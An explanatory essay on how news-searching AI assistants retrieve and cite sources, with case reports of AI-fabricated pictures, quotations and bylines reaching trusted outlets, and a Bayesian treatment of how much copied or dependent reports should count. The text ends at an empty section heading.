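# How AI assistants that search the news should weight sources when trusted outlets publish fabricated material

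## What a news-searching assistant does and what can go wrong

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and bases its answer on them, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity can all do this, and they must for recent events because a model's training data stops at a certain date. Errors in the retrieved pages can then end up in the answer. Assistants rely on established outlets such as broadcasters, national newspapers and news agencies, which are right most of the time. But some of these outlets have published synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI made or materially altered) believing it was real. Contamination is false synthetic content that a normally reliable outlet presents as real. Contamination makes it harder to choose a source weight, which is how much a report from a given source changes the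 assistant's confidence in a claim.

Suppose a user sees a picture of a Tehran street, with yellow cars in front and smoke rising behind the buildings, and asks an assistant whether a missile hit that street. The picture was generated by AI. In *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), Baig and Kietzmann (2026) pointed out that the lettering on a wall and a car is not in any language and that the walls of one building bulge. The picture came from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, whose pictures had been used by several respected outlets, including DW.

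### From the question to the citation

The assistant begins by writing a search request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on current information, Anthropic's servers return the results, and the cycle can repeat, typically one to three times for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The request is rarely the user's own sentence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. The wording could matter a great deal for the Tehran picture. A query for "Tehran missile strike street" will tend to bring up reports that carried the picture, while "Tehran street photo AI-generated" will tend to bring up the fact checks.

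An assistant can choose a source before it has any results by using the "site:" operator, which confines a search to one website. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, a trade-press article by a co-founder of the search consultancy RESONEO, reported that in August 2026 the operator appeared in 3.5% of ChatGPT's queries in the free fast mode and 58.1% in the paid reasoning mode at high effort.

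The search then covers only pages in an index. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites used this file to bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The 63 crawlers in the study include some that gather training data, so a site that bars one of them may still be open to search. For search, OpenAI asks only that a site admit its search crawler. Even so, an outlet that has corrected an article may be closed to an assistant while a site that copied the uncorrected version stays open.

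The assistant then ranks the results. OpenAI says it uses multiple factors meant to surface "relevant, reliable information", but doesn't list them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, reconstructed part of the process from outside by sending 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with web search on. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. At equal rank, a website that the model also named as a recommendation without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. The publisher's name on its own had much less effect. Revealing or masking it on otherwise identical material shifted the model's product rankings only 1.3 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did. These were commercial questions, and an outlet's name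 may well have a larger effect on a disputed news claim. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only about 15% of their cited pages, so two people who ask about the Tehran street may get answers that rest on different evidence.

The model often reads very little of each result. In the 1,200 ChatGPT answers that RESONEO captured in July 2026, the fast mode opened no page in 93% of cases. The model worked from the title and a snippet of about 200 characters. The snippet was taken from around the headline when the page entered the index and stayed unchanged until the next crawl. It can include alt text, the description a website attaches to an image, so an assistant can read "aftermath of a missile strike" without processing the image in which the faults are visible. When ChatGPT did open pages, it used stored copies, some more than 90 days old. OpenAI has not documented these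 mechanisms, and Search Engine Land expects the short snippet to disappear soon.

Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Its wording conveys how much weight it gives a source, even if nobody designed a weighting. "A missile hit the street" treats the report as settled, "DW reported a strike" makes the outlet responsible for the claim, and "a picture from a photo agency appears to show a strike" leaves open whether one happened. The assistant can also abstain, which means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient. Each of Claude's citations includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of quoted text, so a reader can check the sentence against the page, but the citation alone doesn't show whether the page is accurate.

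### Four failures

An answer about the Tehran street can be wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | What it would look like | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | The assistant finds a report of a strike in another district or another month | Comparing the page with the question |
| Misreading | The article has "allegedly shows"; the answer states a fact | Comparing the answer with the page |
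| Unsupported citation | The answer links to an article that never mentions the street | Opening the link |
| Faithful repetition of a false page | The article presents the picture as real, and so does the answer | Evidence from outside the page |

Finding the wrong page is the most common of these failures in ordinary use. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced over 70% of errors to retrieval and found that models almost always extracted the right answer when they had the right page.

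Misreading a single page also seems to be fairly rare in more elaborate systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research agents, programs in which several models pass notes to one another before one writes a report. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in between 0.9% and 14.9% of sampled sentences, while a component that summarised all the documents returned for a query made mistakes in 62.0%. These figures count lost or incomplete citations as well as invented content. They come from an automated judge that matched human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact rates. Most of the trouble arises when a system merges sources and has to track which fact came from which source.

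Citations can also mislead because, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model may answer from memory and then add a plausible link it did not use. Chen and Koudas found that every page GPT-5.4 nano cited had appeared in its search results, whereas RESONEO saw some links in ChatGPT that matched no search result, mostly the home pages of well-known sites. These findings are compatible because Chen and Koudas used OpenAI's interface for programmers, while RESONEO looked at the consumer product, which behaves differently.

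Citation-support checks test whether the cited page contains what the answer claims. They catch misreadings and bad links, but not the faithful repetition of a false page. Under the standard definition, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a source passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". "According to the article, a missile hit this street" passes if the article reports the strike, even if the picture behind the report is fabricated. The paper deliberately leaves source quality to separate measures and assumes that a working system would choose trustworthy sources. When a trusted outlet publishes fabricated material, that assumption fails, and an assistant can mislead the user even if it does everything else correctly.

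### Why a list of good and bad outlets is not enough

The obvious way to choose trustworthy sources is to keep a list. Anthropic lets developers supply a list of websites to allow or to block. Lists work well against unreliable websites, because if most of what a website publishes on a subject is false, its address alone is good evidence that its next article on that subject will be false too. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports an experiment with requests to write articles around false claims. A retrieval system first discarded sources on a list of unreliable ones, then checked each claim against the rest. The rate at which Llama 3.3 70B produced misinformation fell sharply in every language tested.

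A site's address is much less useful to an assistant when a good outlet makes one mistake. Imagine that a broadcaster publishes 1,000 items in a month and one of them contains a fabricated picture. A list that rates the broadcaster as reliable gives that item the same weight as the other 999. Removing the broadcaster from the list would also exclude those 999 sound items, which in a war may include the best reporting available. A developer could block the single article, since Anthropic's lists accept a path within a website, but only after someone has discovered the fabrication.

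Some research builds the same simplification into its tests. *ReliableRAG* (2026), which proposes a method for resisting misinformation, planted three false documents per question and marked them all as low in credibility. In the idealised version of the test, Wikipedia text was given a score of 10 and the planted text a score of 1. A system can do very well on that test and still have no defence against false text with a score of 10.

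### How one item reaches many outlets

If an assistant doubts one outlet's report, finding the same report in other outlets helps only if they found it out for themselves. News agencies collect text and pictures and sell them to newspapers and broadcasters, which use them in their own coverage. Baig and Kietzmann put the number of agency images that DW received in early 2026 at an average of 140,000 a day. No newsroom could check that many, and in Germany a legal doctrine known as the agency privilege generally allows outlets to rely on the authenticity of agency material without checking it themselves.

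Common ownership also puts the same text on several sites. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, note that Advance Publications owns pennlive.com, cleveland.com and al.com, which a search engine treats as different domains, and often syndicates articles among them.

The root source is the first supplier of a report or image. A copy repeats an earlier report, word for word or reworded, without new reporting. An independent report uses information its authors gathered themselves, for instance by going to the street and talking to residents. When five respected outlets publish the Tehran picture, there are five copies and one root source. The credit line can reveal the common origin. DW's credit, "SalamPix/ABACA", names both the supplier and the French agency that passed the picture on, but an outlet that credits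 only the last agency in the chain hides the supplier.

### Corrections, retractions and kill notices

Outlets repair their mistakes in ways that differ in strength. A correction is a published change to a report that otherwise stands. In a retraction, the publisher withdraws a whole report, article or image. A kill notice is a news agency's instruction to its clients to stop using an item and remove it.

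*Criteria 6.5*, part of a filing with the International Fact-Checking Network, reproduces the Reuters news agency's corrections policy. Under the policy, Reuters corrects substantive factual errors, "refiles" a story to fix slips such as typing mistakes, and withdraws or "kills" a story that is totally wrong or too flawed to correct. Each of these requires a line at the top of the text explaining the reason. After a kill, the story disappears from Reuters' own terminals, and the online desk asks customers to remove it, though they can choose not to.

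In March 2024 the Associated Press (AP) retracted a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children because the source, Kensington Palace, appeared to have manipulated it. The Los Angeles Times then told readers, in *AP retracts Kate Middleton photo ‘because it appeared to be manipulated’* (2024), that it was removing the picture as a result. Such retractions were unusual at the time. The Daily Beast reported an estimate by an Agence France-Presse (AFP) executive that manipulation led to perhaps one retraction a year.

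A kill does not always mean that the agency has proved a fabrication. PA Media, the British agency, killed the same photograph because the palace had not answered its questions, according to Press Gazette. An item can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its truth. AFP removed a genuine photograph of the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, after learning that the White House disliked it. Mediaite's *AFP, Getty Images Removed ‘Unflattering’ Photo of Karoline Leavitt* reported that AFP called this an internal editorial decision, and that the picture then disappeared automatically from the library of its distributor, Getty Images. An assistant should therefore look for the stated reason and put little weight on a disappearance without one. Even a well-founded kill only removes the Tehran picture as evidence of a strike, and leaves open whether missiles hit other streets in the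 city.

The notice also has to reach the model. DW placed its correction statements underneath the changed articles, where a 200-character snippet from around the headline would miss them. An explanation at the top, as Reuters requires, is more likely to be included. If an outlet deletes the page, a search engine may keep serving an old copy with no warning.

### AI-assisted articles and fabricated ones

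Newspapers now publish a lot of accurate material that involves AI, and an assistant that rejected every article with signs of AI use would discard it. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers, published between June and September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. Employees of Pangram's maker took part in the study, but a rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of a test set of 1,000 articles. The share labelled as involving AI was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Much of the use was routine. For example, 81% of Advance Publications' weather reports involved AI.

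AI-written articles contained more errors. The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. This is a reason to read AI-written articles more carefully but a poor reason to reject them, since 59% had no such claim. If these rates held across the whole collection, about 2% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim, and about 4.5% would be human-written and contain one. An assistant that screened out AI-written text would therefore miss most of the faulty articles.

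The detector's label also does not show who is responsible for the words. In an article from California's Calexico Chronicle that Pangram classed as human-written, the researchers found a quotation that AI had apparently written and that someone had probably given to the reporter in that form. If the person quoted approved the words, the quotation is genuine, even if it sounds stilted. If nobody had issued it, the article would contain a fabrication, and an assistant would have reason to disbelieve it.

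## Case reports: how fabricated material entered trusted outlets

Fabricated material has reached trusted outlets through photo agencies, social media, opinion-page submissions and freelance pitches. Some of it came from influence operations, some from hobbyists and some from writers who apparently just wanted a fee. The fabrications fall into four kinds: a fake picture of a real event, a real picture that someone altered, an invented quotation and an invented author. An article can contain more than one of these.

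### SalamPix: one supplier, many newsrooms

SalamPix, the Iranian agency behind the Tehran street picture, supplied Abaca Press in France. Abaca passed SalamPix pictures to ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands, and to three German picture agencies: dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news service, took pictures from ANP, and the magazine Der Spiegel took them from the three German agencies. Deutsche Welle's pictures also came through Abaca.

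According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, which relays Der Spiegel's findings, an Iranian photographer admitted supplying some of the pictures from a platform run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work. Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Die Welt, the taz and the public broadcasters WDR and Deutschlandfunk were also affected.

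Photo agencies check suppliers more than they check pictures. Paul Melcher, a former photo-agency executive, explains in Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* that an agency vets a supplier once and then treats everything that supplier sends as verified. ANP alone handles about 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies. Each later company in the supply chain relied on the one before it. Der Spiegel got its pictures from three reputable suppliers, but their names added little assurance because all three had relied on Abaca.

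The Belgian agency Belga raised the first doubts and tipped off ANP, which examined the pictures' metadata, ran forensic checks and then blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures at once. That is less than 2% of what ANP handles in a day, and the pictures were suspected rather than proven fakes. ANP alerted RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the blocked pictures.

Der Spiegel then asked Neuramancer, a German forensics company, to examine five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. It found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, and no evidence of fabrication in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls. The supplier's name was therefore a good reason to suspect a picture, but not proof that it was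 fake.

The problem may have gone on for years. When DW looked through older SalamPix material, Baig and Kietzmann found a picture that supposedly showed protesters clashing with security forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. It had deformed hands and misaligned windows, both typical faults of image generators at the time. If SalamPix supplied the picture then, it went unnoticed for more than three years.

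The fakes also did not all favour one side. Some of SalamPix's material came from an IRGC platform, but one of its pictures was damaging to the Iranian government. Its caption was about security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January 2026. An assistant could not have caught the problem just by looking for pro-government material.

But an assistant can also distrust this path too much. On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took authentic pictures of the site for an Iranian state-affiliated outlet. The pictures reached The Telegraph and The Guardian through the agencies Parspix and Abaca. An X user then posted "heatmaps" and outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT as proof that they were probably AI-generated, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. An assistant that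 discounted everything with Abaca in the credit line would have lost good evidence of a real strike.

### Fake pictures of real events

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The US government confirmed the capture, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* noted that the government had released no official picture of him in custody. Editors therefore had no official photo of him in custody to run with a major story.

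Fakes appeared almost immediately. One came from an X user who goes by Ian Weber and told the news agency AFP he was an "AI video art enthusiast" based in Spain. Ground News' *I never expected this, says Maduro's AI image creator who went viral* reports that Weber gave Google's Gemini a simple prompt, cut off the watermark and posted the picture about 20 minutes after President Trump announced Maduro's capture. The Daily Tribune's *‘Never expected this’: Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward*, which carries AFP's interview, reports that he was shocked when it drew millions of views.

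The Berliner Morgenpost, a Funke group newspaper, published an apparently different fake, which showed Maduro in handcuffs and was credited to "ddp/WD/Polaris". The photo agency Polaris had supplied it to its partner ddp without an AI label. Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review*, an automated summary of press coverage, lists the faults that AFP's analysts noticed. A soldier's hand lacked a little finger, and Maduro's shirt was soaked in blood while his undershirt was largely clean. The agency ddp, which was also in the chain that distributed SalamPix images, had passed on the Maduro fake two months before ANP blocked SalamPix.

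In *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, the Australian news agency AAP examined what seems to be the same picture and doubted it partly because no credible outlet had published it. That test is sensible and easy for an assistant to apply, but it stops working once a paper like the Berliner Morgenpost prints the picture.

An old fake can also re-enter the news. In March 2026 several Taiwanese outlets, including SETN, ETtoday and the Liberty Times, ran an AI-generated picture of Maduro in a solitary cell with a story about him shouting at night that he was the president of Venezuela. Fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2026) pointed out that the picture was two months old and that Colombia Check had already examined it in January. Because several outlets published it in the same week, it could have looked freshly confirmed.

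After a magnitude 6.0 earthquake killed more than 800 people in eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025, the British outlets MailOnline, the Daily Express, the Mirror and The Sun used two pictures of ruined buildings under a moonlit sky. The Times used one of them. The pictures apparently came from social media. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) found strong evidence that both were made or edited with AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they were most likely fully AI-generated. Full Fact could not rule out that parts of them showed real damage.

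Four of the newspapers credited the pictures to X rather than to whoever made them, and The Times gave no credit. The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted the pictures on X within hours of the earthquake, and MailOnline later said its copies came from "an established Afghan news website". Full Fact could not establish where Shamshad got them. A local broadcaster is often a good source on a local disaster, which may be why the pictures looked safe to use.

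### Real pictures, altered

MS NOW, the American news channel formerly called MSNBC, broadcast and published an AI-enhanced portrait of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. According to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti*, an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, the alteration made Pretti look more attractive, and the channel had not known the image was altered. The entry does not explain how the portrait reached the newsroom. The case does show that an altered picture can mislead even when the person and the event are real.

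Older alterations changed more important facts. In 2006 Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, made the smoke over Beirut look heavier, and Reuters withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs. In 2008 the IRGC got a doctored photograph of a missile launch onto front pages worldwide through AFP. Kaptur recalls that it had an extra missile, which hid a misfire. The alteration changed how many missiles appeared to have worked, which a military analyst would want to know. The Pretti portrait had no comparable effect on the account of the shooting.

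### Invented quotations

Freelance writers have supplied trusted outlets with fabricated quotations. *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026), describes the work of Victoria Goldiee. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto publication The Local, grew suspicious after commissioning an article from Goldiee. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed denied speaking to her, as did people quoted in her earlier articles, including a professor in a 2024 piece about climate change memes.

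The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland published an article by Goldiee about the future of law on the country's high streets. The journal's editor, Joshua King, concluded that she had probably fabricated the quotations and attributed them to real interviewees. An assistant that checked only whether those people existed would have found that they did. To check the quotations, it would have needed an earlier statement in which they expressed the same view, or a reply from them.

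Newspapers sometimes interview a source who is not a real expert. In April 2025 Press Gazette found that dozens of British and American stories had quoted fake or dubious experts. Companies selling products such as vapes and CBD oil were apparently using AI to answer journalists' requests for comment, hoping to get links from news sites and rank higher in search results. A journalist may quote such a reply accurately but wrongly present it as expert comment.

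Several outlets can publish the same fabrication when they share a supplier. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce it for King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and a handful of American newspapers carried it. The Sun-Times admitted that its editors had not reviewed the section and that the paper had not told readers it came from another company.

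### Invented authors

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed an Iranian operation that the company named Bogus Bylines. The operators had placed almost 100 articles in more than a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented writers, according to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026). They asked ChatGPT to assess a draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines, approved the revisions it suggested, and then asked it for a covering email to the editor. They typed their instructions in Persian and hid their location, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

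The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column about the consequences of the war with Iran by "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. Because of that relationship, Adlerstein did not separately verify who Hoskins was, and PeaceVoice said it hadn't known who he was either. The paper had relied on a familiar supplier, much as Der Spiegel had relied on its picture agencies.

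The invented writers also built up credentials. "Michael Harrison" had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook and a professional biography written by ChatGPT. An editor or AI assistant that searched for one of the names could find a biography, profiles and earlier articles in real publications, and each new article made the next pitch more convincing. But the information platforms displayed about Hoskins's accounts pointed to activity in Iran, and the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign.

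The articles gave the operation a larger audience than its social media comments did. One outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers in August 2026. OpenAI rated the articles level 4 on its six-level impact scale and the comments, which attracted only a few likes, level 2. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said the operators were "trying to hijack real publications to get in front of readers". OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, though it resembled the work of firms paid to run influence campaigns. OpenAI had closed all the accounts by August, but the latest article appeared in October.

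Two of the seven writers had submitted to Antiwar.com, an American website that accepts opinion articles from outside contributors. Anzalone and Garris (2026) describe in *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site* how the staff became suspicious. AI-detection programs were little help because they tended to flag clean, well-organised prose. Better clues came when some writers refused to talk on the phone and one writer's article arrived from another's email address.

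The website then used ChatGPT to compare a year of its articles and the metadata of the original Word files. The comparison turned up a second group of at least three suspicious writers, previously unknown to OpenAI. Nimmo thought they looked like a different operation with a similar approach. Some of the writers in the two groups had bylines going back to 2021, and between them they had appeared in about half a dozen other outlets. The evidence about the second group is weaker because it rests largely on similarities in style and metadata that ChatGPT picked out.

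The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* describes an earlier campaign that used the same tactic. Columns by "Raphael Badani", a supposed consultant on geopolitical risk, appeared in outlets including Newsmax, the Washington Examiner and The National Interest. In Bogus Bylines, ChatGPT made the tactic easier by helping with English and with each outlet's requirements.

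Other invented authors seem to have had no political purpose. Wired and Business Insider published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", many of which named people Press Gazette could not trace. Wired admitted that Blanchard's story had not received a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, though first-time contributors should generally get both. Business Insider eventually removed 38 first-person essays after an investigation. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press published a column on the gig economy by another writer who did not exist. Its opinion editor then found that an editor at another newsroom had already recognized the same writer as fake but had not warned the Free Press.

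### What remains true in a contaminated article

In most of these articles a reader could have kept the main event and dropped only some of the details.

| Kind of fabrication | Case | What a reader could keep | What a reader should have dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event, fake picture | SalamPix's picture of a gunman, January 2026 | Security forces violently suppressed protests | This gunman and this scene |
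| Real event, fake picture | Maduro in handcuffs | US forces captured Maduro | The blood and the scar on the forehead |
| Real event, fake picture | Afghan earthquake | The earthquake and the death toll | The appearance of the ruined village |
| Real picture, altered | Alex Pretti | Federal agents shot Pretti dead | The altered features of Pretti's face |
| Real picture, altered | Missile launch, 2008 | Iran launched missiles | The launch of the added missile |
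| Invented quotation | Scottish law article | The people named exist | The views attributed to them |
| Invented author of an argument | Hoskins column | Facts confirmed elsewhere, and the argument on its merits | An American freelancer wrote it |
| Invented author of personal testimony | Blanchard's articles | Only what other sources confirm | The people and experiences described |

A claim linked to fabricated material can still be used if it has independent support. Human rights organisations documented the crackdown in Iran, for example, and The Decoder cites estimates of between 7,000 and 36,500 civilian deaths. A claim about the condition of an Iranian aircraft carrier might rest entirely on the aerial picture, in which case it should be dropped too. Maduro may still have been injured during the capture, but the picture of the bloody shirt is not evidence that he was.

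As Mina points out, a Bogus Bylines opinion article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who produced it. An assistant can assess that argument as it would any other. But if a user asks what American commentators think about the war, the articles are worthless as evidence, and the assistant should not count seven bylines as seven people. A false identity undermines personal testimony more than an argument, because testimony has value only if the person exists and had the experience.

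### How often this happens

Case reports are good evidence of how fabricated material reaches outlets and who supplies it, and they give some idea of speed. Weber's picture was online within about 20 minutes and the Afghan pictures within hours, while SalamPix's older material may have escaped notice for years. Case reports are poor evidence of how often this happens, because they include only the fabrications that someone noticed.

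Discovery often depended on luck. Belga tipped off ANP. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious when its writer sent an invoice under a different name, and Wired did when Blanchard made an unusual request for payment. A fabricator who avoids such slips may never appear in any list. OpenAI had unusual insight into Bogus Bylines because the operators used its product. An operation that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record with a developer.

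Surveys have a similar limitation, because outlets can report only the mistakes they know about. Kaptur reports on a 2026 survey of 534 people in the picture industry by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hannover and former head of a photo agency. It found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, and the increase could mean that more fakes got through, that outlets became better at finding them, or both. An outlet that published one fake in a year also counts the same in this figure as one that published a hundred.

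Melcher argues that agencies remain the cleanest part of the chain. Among the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings, AI pictures made up 0.015% of the catalogue. But agencies can count only the AI pictures they know about, so until March 2026 such a count would have missed SalamPix's fakes. Melcher also estimates that the chain works for about 99.9% of pictures, but gives no measurement to support this. ANP's 1,000 blocked pictures don't provide a rate either, because they had built up over an unknown period and some were probably genuine.

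Calculating a rate requires checking every item in a defined set. In January 2023, after readers learned that the technology website CNET had been publishing AI-written explainers on personal finance, CNET audited all 77 of them. It issued corrections on 41, or 53%, though many of the faults were minor. That figure applies only to one early tool at one website. To get a comparable figure for news pictures, researchers would have to draw a random sample from an agency's database and check every picture in that sample, including those nobody had reason to doubt.

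## Probability theory: how much a report from a reliable outlet should count

Probability theory shows how much a given failure rate should matter, although case reports do not supply the rate itself. Suppose a respected broadcaster reports that a missile hit the Tehran street in SalamPix's picture. This example uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones, to work out how much more confident an assistant should become that the strike happened.

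### One report

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the assistant's prior probability that a missile hit the street is 0.2. In normal times the broadcaster would report a strike with probability 0.6 if it had happened and 0.03 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.03 = 20. The report therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 5, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.83.

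In a crisis, more fakes circulate and fewer reporters can reach the scene. If the chance of running a false report rises from 0.03 to 0.12, the likelihood ratio falls to 5 and the same report raises the probability only to 0.56. The broadcaster's report is now moderate rather than strong evidence, though the broadcaster still rejects 88% of false claims of this kind.

An outlet's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its source weight on a particular claim. The same broadcaster may be right in 98% of its reports because most of them cover court hearings, football results and other things it can easily check. The ratio also depends on how often the outlet reports events that did happen. If the authorities closed off the area and that rate fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio would halve to 2.5 and the probability that the claim is true would reach only 0.38, even if the broadcaster became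 no more gullible.

### Six outlets

Suppose five more outlets with the same error rates report the strike during the crisis. If all six gathered the information independently, their ratios multiply to 5 to the sixth power, or 15,625, which raises the odds to about 3,900 to 1 and the probability to 0.9997. If all six took the picture from one supplier and none of them checked it, six reports are as probable as one, both when the claim is true and when it is false, so the ratio stays at 5 and the probability at 0.56.

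The six web pages might look the same in both cases. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule can give the correct probability in both cases from the content of the reports alone. In the proof, two sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on a claim that started at even odds. The correct probability is 0.70 if one copied the other and about 0.845 if they worked independently, so any single answer must be off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. With two outlets in the Tehran example, the correct answers are further apart, at 0.56 and 0.86.

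The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network creates many false identities. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond the reports already in hand. An honest outlet can publish such a report under its own byline and in its own wording.

### Partial dependence

Many real cases fall between the extremes. One outlet might use the supplier's picture but also telephone a resident of the street. The usual way to handle this is to work out the effective number of sources, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much evidence:

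effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of reports and ρ is the dependence between them, from 0 for fully independent reports to 1 for pure copies. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) uses this formula to discount reports with a common origin. In the Tehran example, six reports with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.71 independent ones. Raising 5 to the power of 1.71 gives a ratio of about 16 and a probability of 0.80. At ρ = 0.9, the effective number of reports is 1.09 and the probability is 0.59. Extra outlets soon add little, because at ρ = 0.5 the effective number never reaches 2, and even a hundred outlets could not raise the probability above 0.86.

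Bara derives the formula by supposing that each outlet publishes an estimate of a quantity, such as the number of casualties. Each estimate contains an error from the common source, with variance σ², and an error of the outlet's own, with variance ν². Averaging m reports reduces the variance from the outlets' own errors to ν²/m but leaves σ² unchanged, because every report contains the same source error. The formula follows exactly if ρ is the common source's share of the total variance, σ²/(σ² + ν²). It requires errors that follow a bell curve, have the same variance at every outlet and are equally dependent for every pair of outlets.

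The formula is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports, such as whether a missile hit a street. Wu calls it a heuristic that is exact only when ρ is 0 or 1. The error can be small. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for a source that issues three yes-or-no reports, each correct 65% of the time. When the three agreed, they were worth 1.70 independent reports at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, compared with 1.88 and 1.36 under the formula.

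The formula is further off when only some of the outlets copied. Suppose five of the six used the supplier's picture and the sixth sent a reporter to the street. There are two root sources, so the correct probability is 0.86. But the formula gives only 0.70 when it uses the average dependence across all pairs of outlets, 0.67, because it discounts the sixth outlet's independent report as much as the copies. Wu's remedy is to group reports with a common origin and apply the discount only within each group.

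The formula can also make an assistant too confident. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that all six outlets copied one supplier and that all six worked independently. The correlation between any two outlets is then 0.5, and the formula gives 0.80, but the correct answer is 0.57. If the story were true, six independent outlets would all have run it only about 5% of the time (0.6 to the sixth power), whereas six outlets copying one supplier would all have run it 60% of the time. The fact that all six ran it therefore raises the probability that they all copied from 50% to 96%.

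Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that more agreement among witnesses can reduce confidence that they are right. They considered police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. They cite a rule in ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges unanimously condemned him to death. A shared picture supplier is the news equivalent of a biased line-up, since it can make every outlet agree whether or not anything happened.

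### Detecting copies

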